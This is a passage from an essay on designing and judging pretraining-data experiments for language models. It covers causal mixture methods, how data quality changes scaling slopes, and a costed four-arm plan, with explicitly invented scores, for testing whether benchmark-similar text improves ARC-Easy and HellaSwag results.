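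But here there is no confounding to remove, because Tang and colleagues drew the mixtures without looking at the pools. X can therefore predict T only by chance, and subtracting its prediction should do little more than subtract an average. They say that the random draws satisfy the key causal assumption by design. The adjustment can still reduce noise, because it removes score differences that come from the pools. The table shows how much this helped by comparing the method with simpler versions, using average scores on the benchmarks used to develop the method.

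| Method for choosing the mixture | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| CausalMix, mixture calculated directly | 33.94 | 61.84 |
| CausalMix, mixture found by search | 32.81 | 62.28 |
| Ordinary regression on the mixture | 33.29 | 61.30 |
| Ordinary regression on the mixture and pool features | 32.66 | 59.65 |

The plain regression on the mixture, which is close to RegMix, came within a point of the best version at both sizes and beat one of the two CausalMix versions at the smaller size. Differences this small could be noise. On a separate set of benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model trained on equal shares scored higher (49.55) than the one trained on the mixture found by search (47.98).

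Causal vocabulary is still useful for stating exactly what an experiment estimates and when the estimate would fail. For example, Tang and colleagues warn that the causal interpretation weakens if the experimenter uses early results to choose later mixtures. But random assignment justifies conclusions only about models like those in the experiment. Applying a surface fitted at 0.5 billion parameters to a 7-billion-parameter model is an extrapolation, and no method of adjusting for confounding makes it safer.

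### Does better data change the slope or only the level?

Whether a ranking survives extrapolation depends on how data affects the scaling curve. Suppose that the part of the loss that more data can remove is B × D^(−β), where D is the number of training tokens in billions. Changing B moves the whole curve up or down, while changing β alters how fast the loss falls. Here are three invented corpora:

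| Corpus | B | β | 10 billion tokens | 100 billion | 1 trillion | 10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Second | 1.26 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Third | 1.26 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.13 |

The first corpus beats the second at every run length, so a short run is enough to choose between them. The third starts behind the first, catches up at about 100 billion tokens and performs better after that.

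In the largest study of this question, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained over 2,000 models on 23 versions of a web corpus. Fourteen versions came from filters, such as removing offensive pages, near-duplicates or pages with short sentences. For the other nine, a language model had rewritten some or all of the text. The models had 100 million to 8 billion parameters and trained on 100 million to 200 billion tokens. For each version, the researchers fitted

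L = A × N^(−α) + B × D^(−β) + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. They found that the changes to the data affected the exponents as well as A and B. Many of the fitted curves cross, and the best mixture of natural and rewritten text changes with compute. They conclude that small experiments often give misleading rankings.

This conclusion is plausible, but the crossings are uncertain. All the models used the same peak learning rate, whatever their size or corpus, so tuning may explain some of the differences in slope. The curves show loss, not benchmark scores, and they extend far beyond the data. The largest runs used at most about 4 × 10²¹ operations, while the plots mark the compute of Llama 3.1, a 405-billion-parameter model from 2024, at nearly 10,000 times as much.

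The fits are also unstable. Natural text is never fully predictable, so E should be clearly above zero, but the fitted value was below 0.1 for 59% of the pairs of training and test corpora. The exponents and coefficients were strongly correlated (0.88 to 0.97), which may be partly an artefact, because a slightly steeper curve through the same points needs a larger coefficient. Ardalani and colleagues report that a more stable fitting method gave the same general trends. This supports the claim that slopes differ, but gives less support to their more striking numbers, such as a 100-fold reduction in compute from removing exact duplicates that made up only 17% of the corpus.

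### From a billion parameters to the frontier

Results from these small runs may not apply to the models people use. By the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token, a DataDecide target run takes about 7 × 10²⁰ operations and Llama 3.1 took about 3.8 × 10²⁵, over 50,000 times as many. The step from 150 million to 1 billion parameters, where one pair of datasets in five was ranked in the wrong order, is only a 50-fold increase in compute. Reaching Llama 3.1 would take nearly three more 50-fold increases. Today's frontier models use even more compute, and they are often judged on tasks where a 1-billion-parameter model scores zero.

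Results can still carry over when the gap in scale is large. RegMix predicted rankings almost perfectly across a 25,000-fold increase in compute, and the mixtures it chose beat human-chosen ones in models with up to 7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. Large differences between corpora therefore seem to persist at much larger scales. Most controlled experiments produce small differences, for which the evidence is much weaker.

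Several of the known failures also have identifiable causes. Run length changes how often the data repeats, but subsampling can correct for this. A shared learning rate can favour one corpus, which an experimenter can fix by tuning the rate separately for each. The best mixture can also change with model size, as it does in the capacity-aware law and in the BETR experiments, where larger models needed less filtering. An experimenter can't correct for this at a single size, but can detect it by repeating the comparison at two or three sizes and checking whether the difference between the arms grows or shrinks.

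How much the objection matters depends on the claim. If exam-like pages raise chemistry scores in a well-controlled experiment with 1-billion-parameter models, then similarity affects performance in those models, even if it doesn't in frontier models. The claim that the same pages would help a frontier model is reasonable if the effect is large, holds steady or grows over a wide range of model sizes, and doesn't depend on a source that the larger run would exhaust. If the arms differ by a point at one small size, even the direction of the effect in a frontier model is close to a guess.

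## A worked plan for testing the similarity hypothesis

A small team could run the causal test of the similarity hypothesis that Yauney and colleagues proposed. Renting the computing for two benchmarks would cost about $28,000. This plan uses real benchmarks and published model sizes, but all its scores are invented.

### Two benchmarks and four arms

Benchmark A is ARC-Easy, which tests school science, and benchmark B is HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the likely continuation of an everyday description. Magnusson and colleagues report that small models score meaningfully above chance on nine of ten benchmarks, including these two. Leaked questions are also rare. Kim and colleagues searched samples of four corpora for 13-word runs shared with benchmark items and found matches for at most 0.06% of ARC-Easy items and 0.29% of HellaSwag items.

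The two benchmarks also seem to depend on different text. In the BETR study, the model whose data targeted ARC-Easy beat the one whose data targeted HellaSwag by 7.0 points on ARC-Easy but scored 3.1 points lower on HellaSwag. The average advantage of matching data was about 5 points. Those models were much larger and their data much more narrowly selected, so the effect here will probably be smaller.

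The team trains models on four versions of a corpus:

| Arm | Pages removed | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | None | Shows whether swapping pages does harm by itself |
| Random removal | A random fifth | Shows the cost of losing ordinary pages |
| ARC removal | The fifth most similar to ARC-Easy | Test arm for ARC-Easy, control for HellaSwag |
| HellaSwag removal | The fifth most similar to HellaSwag | Test arm for HellaSwag, control for ARC-Easy |

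To build them, the team scores pages by their similarity to each benchmark's training questions. Avoiding the test questions barely lowers scores. BETR's models averaged 62.3 when it targeted training questions and 62.4 when it targeted test questions. The team then sorts the pages into cells by length, quality and format. For each removal arm, it removes a fifth of the tokens from every cell, so the three sets of removed pages match on all three properties. All three arms get the same replacement pages, which come from the same cells of a reserve of pages unlike either benchmark.

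The experiment needs separate cells for format because a small amount of text in the right format can have a large effect. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes two runs that continued from the same checkpoint, one with 7% instruction data and one without. The instruction data raised MMLU by about 7 points. If one removal took out more question-and-answer pages than the other, the effect of format could easily be mistaken for an effect of similarity.

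Removing a fixed share of pages is safer than removing every page above a similarity threshold. Even the highest-ranked pages in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with their closest benchmark question, so a threshold of 0.8 would have removed almost nothing.

Some pages will be among the most similar to both benchmarks, and the team should remove these from both targeted arms. These pages then can't contribute to the difference between the arms, but leaving them in would give both models another chance to learn what they would have learned from the other removed pages.

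Finally, the team compares the finished corpora on properties it did not use for matching, such as website, year and dialect, because filters often remove more than their designers intended. For example, Frauen and colleagues cite evidence that toxicity filters can remove a disproportionate amount of text written in dialect.

### The main estimate

Let Y_A(−B) be the average score on benchmark A of models trained without B-like text, and define the other three averages in the same way. The main estimate is

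effect = ½ { [Y_A(−B) − Y_A(−A)] + [Y_B(−A) − Y_B(−B)] }

The first bracket is how much worse models do on ARC-Easy when trained without ARC-like pages than when trained without HellaSwag-like pages. The second is the same comparison for HellaSwag, with the two page types swapped. The scores below are invented averages over eight seeds, and each is the right answer's share of the probability, in percent.

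| Arm | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 52.0 | 38.0 |
| Random removal | 51.9 | 37.9 |
| ARC removal | 49.1 | 37.1 |
| HellaSwag removal | 51.7 | 36.7 |

The loss is 51.7 − 49.1 = 2.6 points on ARC-Easy and 37.1 − 36.7 = 0.4 points on HellaSwag, so the estimate is their average, 1.5 points.

The average is more reliable than either half, because one set of pages may be more useful for every test. These scores assume that removing the ARC-like pages lowers the score on any test by 0.9 points, while removing the HellaSwag-like pages lowers it by 0.3. They also assume that removing the pages similar to a test lowers the score by a further 2.0 points on ARC-Easy and 1.0 on HellaSwag. The 0.6-point difference in general usefulness raises the ARC-Easy half from 2.0 to 2.6 and lowers the HellaSwag half from 1.0 to 0.4. It cancels in the average, which is 1.5, the correct average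 of 2.0 and 1.0.

The effect of general usefulness cancels completely only if it is the same on both tests. If ARC-Easy were twice as sensitive to general usefulness, the estimate would be 1.8 instead of 1.5. Matching the removed pages on quality keeps this error small by making the two sets more equally useful.

### What eight seeds can detect

Suppose that scores on each test have a standard deviation σ of 1 point among runs, and that the noise in all the scores is independent. Each of the four averages in the formula then has a variance of 1/8. Adding the four variances and multiplying by ¼, because of the ½ in front, gives

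SE = √(¼ × 4 × ⅛) = 0.35

The smallest effect the team has an 80% chance of detecting is 2.80 standard errors, or 0.99 points. This rises to about 1.1 points if the team has to estimate σ from the same runs. With only one of the two benchmarks, it would be 1.4 points even if σ were known.

A model's scores on the two tests may be correlated. If a lucky seed tends to raise both, much of that seed's effect cancels, because the formula adds each arm's score on one test and subtracts its score on the other. With a correlation of 0.5, eight seeds could be enough to detect an effect of 0.7 points. A negative correlation would make the estimate noisier than if the scores were independent.

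The value of σ is also a guess. If σ were 2 points, the highest value in DataDecide, the smallest detectable effect would double. Kim and colleagues report values of only 0.08 to 0.53 for averages over seven tasks, but single tasks usually vary more.

Before training anything, the team can check whether the corpora differ enough to be worth comparing. When Kim and colleagues varied similarity within a corpus, accuracy rose by about 14 points for each one-bit drop in cross-entropy on DCLM and about 8 on FineWeb-Edu. At those rates, a difference of only 0.05 bits between the two targeted arms would change accuracy by 0.4 to 0.7 points, which the team probably couldn't detect with eight seeds. A difference of 0.125 bits would change it by at least 1 point. The check is rough because the rates come from larger models and from averages of seven tasks, but it takes almost no compute.

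### What it costs

The model sizes and run lengths come from DataDecide. The plan has 32 small runs, eight for each arm, followed by nine large ones, three for each arm except the unchanged corpus. The usual estimate of the computation is

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

The next table assumes that each GPU, the kind of processor used for training, performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.

| | Small runs | Large runs |
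|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 150 million | 1 billion |
| Tokens | 15 billion | 100 billion |
| Operations per run | 1.35 × 10¹⁹ | 6 × 10²⁰ |
| GPU-hours per run | 9.4 | 417 |
| Number of runs | 32 | 9 |
| Total GPU-hours | 300 | 3,750 |
| Total at speeds reported for similar models | 800 | 5,950 |

The assumed speed is about 40% of the theoretical maximum of Nvidia's H100, a common GPU. This is a reasonable middle value, since O'Brien and colleagues reached 56% with their 6.9-billion-parameter models and *Mecellem Models* (2026) reports about 20% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

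Very small models tend to use the hardware less efficiently. *Neurograf v1* (2026), a report on a family of Romanian models, reports 664,000 tokens per second for a 160-million-parameter model on four H100s. At that speed, one of the small runs would take 25 GPU-hours instead of 9.4. For the large runs, Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) reports 42,000 tokens per second per H100 with a 1-billion-parameter model, or about 660 GPU-hours for 100 billion tokens. The bottom row of the table uses these speeds and totals 6,750 GPU-hours.

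Renting an H100 cost $2.95 an hour on 28 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that price, the small runs would cost about $2,400 and the whole plan about $20,000. Prices vary widely between sellers. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported a median advertised price of $3.53.

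The team should also budget for failed runs and debugging. *DataComp-LM* (2024), the paper behind the DCLM corpora, tracked 859,000 GPU-hours of training but estimated the true total at 1.2 million, 40% higher. The same overhead would bring this plan to about 9,450 GPU-hours, or $28,000. Even that could be too low, since DataDecide took about 820,000 GPU-hours, more than ten times what the formula gives for its 1,050 models at the assumed speed. The team can find out cheaply how far off the estimate is by doing the small runs before paying for the large ones.

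### What to fix before training

The team should write down the main estimate, the scoring rule and the number of seeds before it trains the first model. The right answer's share of the probability is the best main score here, with raw probability and accuracy as secondary results.

The plan also needs a rule for odd runs, such as repeating any run that crashes because of a hardware fault and keeping every run that finishes, whatever its score. All arms should use the same learning rate, but a few extra small runs at half and double that rate would show whether the result depends on it. No page should appear twice in a run of either size, so that repetition can't explain a difference between small and large models.

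A mistake in the scoring program could spoil every comparison. Hugging Face recommends first reproducing the published scores of known models, and DataDecide's released models are convenient for this.

Before seeing any results, the team should also decide what size of effect would be too small to matter, say 1 point, and what result from the small runs would justify the large ones, because the results could sway both choices. If the team does the large runs only after an impressive result from the small ones, that first result will tend to exaggerate the effect, so the estimate of its size should rely more on the large runs.

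### Reading the results

| Result | Most likely meaning | Other explanations to check |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted loss: each test falls mainly when its own kind of text is missing | Similar text improves performance on these tasks | Leaked questions; a mismatch in format |
| Equal loss: both targeted removals lower both tests by the same amount | The removed pages were useful in general | The two sets of removed pages were too alike |
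| No loss in any arm | The models did not need the removed pages | Incomplete removal; scores near chance; too much noise |
| Targeted loss at one model size only | The effect depends on size | Noise, especially in the large runs |

The invented scores would count as a targeted loss, because the 95% interval for the effect is 0.7 to 2.3 points. That would be good evidence for the similarity hypothesis at this model size. It would not explain why the model does better on ARC-Easy than on HellaSwag, because the gap is 14 points on the unchanged corpus and the effect of similarity is about a tenth of that.

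A team running a simpler experiment would misread the second result. Suppose each targeted removal lowers scores on both tests by 1 point compared with random removal. A team that trained only the random and ARC arms, and tested them only on ARC-Easy, would report that similarity raises the score by 1 point, although the crossed estimate is zero. If random removal also lowers the scores, the replacement pages are probably worse than the ones they replaced.

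Finding no loss is informative only if the interval is narrow. With an estimate of 0.1 points, it would run from about −0.7 to 0.9, which rules out an effect of 1 point but not one of half a point. The models may also have learned the same things from the remaining pages, as Nadkarni and colleagues found with facts whose documents they had removed. This is a particular worry for HellaSwag, because knowledge of how everyday events unfold may well be spread through ordinary text. The BETR researchers suggest that matching data helps less in such cases, and most when the relevant information is concentrated in certain documents.

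A loss at only one size is the hardest result to interpret. With three seeds per arm, the large runs can detect an effect of about 2.2 points, so they could easily miss a smaller effect that the small runs found. The team should test the difference between the two estimates directly. If the effect is 1.5 points in the small models and 0.6 in the large ones, the difference is 0.9 with a standard error of 0.68, which is compatible with the effect being the same at both sizes.

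If the effect really shrinks, larger models may be better at learning from less similar text, which would fit the BETR finding that they need less filtering. It would also be an exception to Hugging Face's rule of thumb that a change that hurts small models can be ruled out for large ones. If the effect appears only in the large models, the small ones may have been too weak to use the removed text. Either way, the small runs would be a poor guide to this choice of data.

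### A checklist for judging someone else's experiment

Most published experiments fall short on some of these questions. An experiment that falls short on any of the first five usually can't support a causal claim about similarity. Falling short on the others mostly limits how large or general a claim it can support.

1. What text replaced the text that the researchers removed, or made room for the text they added?
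2. Did every arm have the same number of training tokens, the same model and the same settings?
3. Does a second measure of similarity confirm that the corpora differ in the intended way?
4. Is there a control that changed just as much text, with pages of similar length, quality and format?
5. How many models did the researchers train from scratch for each arm? Extra test questions and extra checkpoints don't count.
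6. Did they select pages with practice questions, and search every arm for the test questions?
7. Were the models clearly above chance on each test, and clearly below a perfect score?
8. Did the change affect the target test more than an unrelated one? Did the reverse change have the reverse effect?
9. If they report an effect, does its interval exclude zero? If they report none, does the interval exclude an effect large enough to matter?
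10. Did they choose the main comparison before training, and do they report every benchmark and mixture they tried?
11. Did they test the models at the stage of training that the conclusion is about?
12. Did they repeat the comparison at a second model size, without changing how often the data repeats?
13. Does the conclusion stop at what changing the corpus did to a score, or does it go on to explain why models find one task harder than another?
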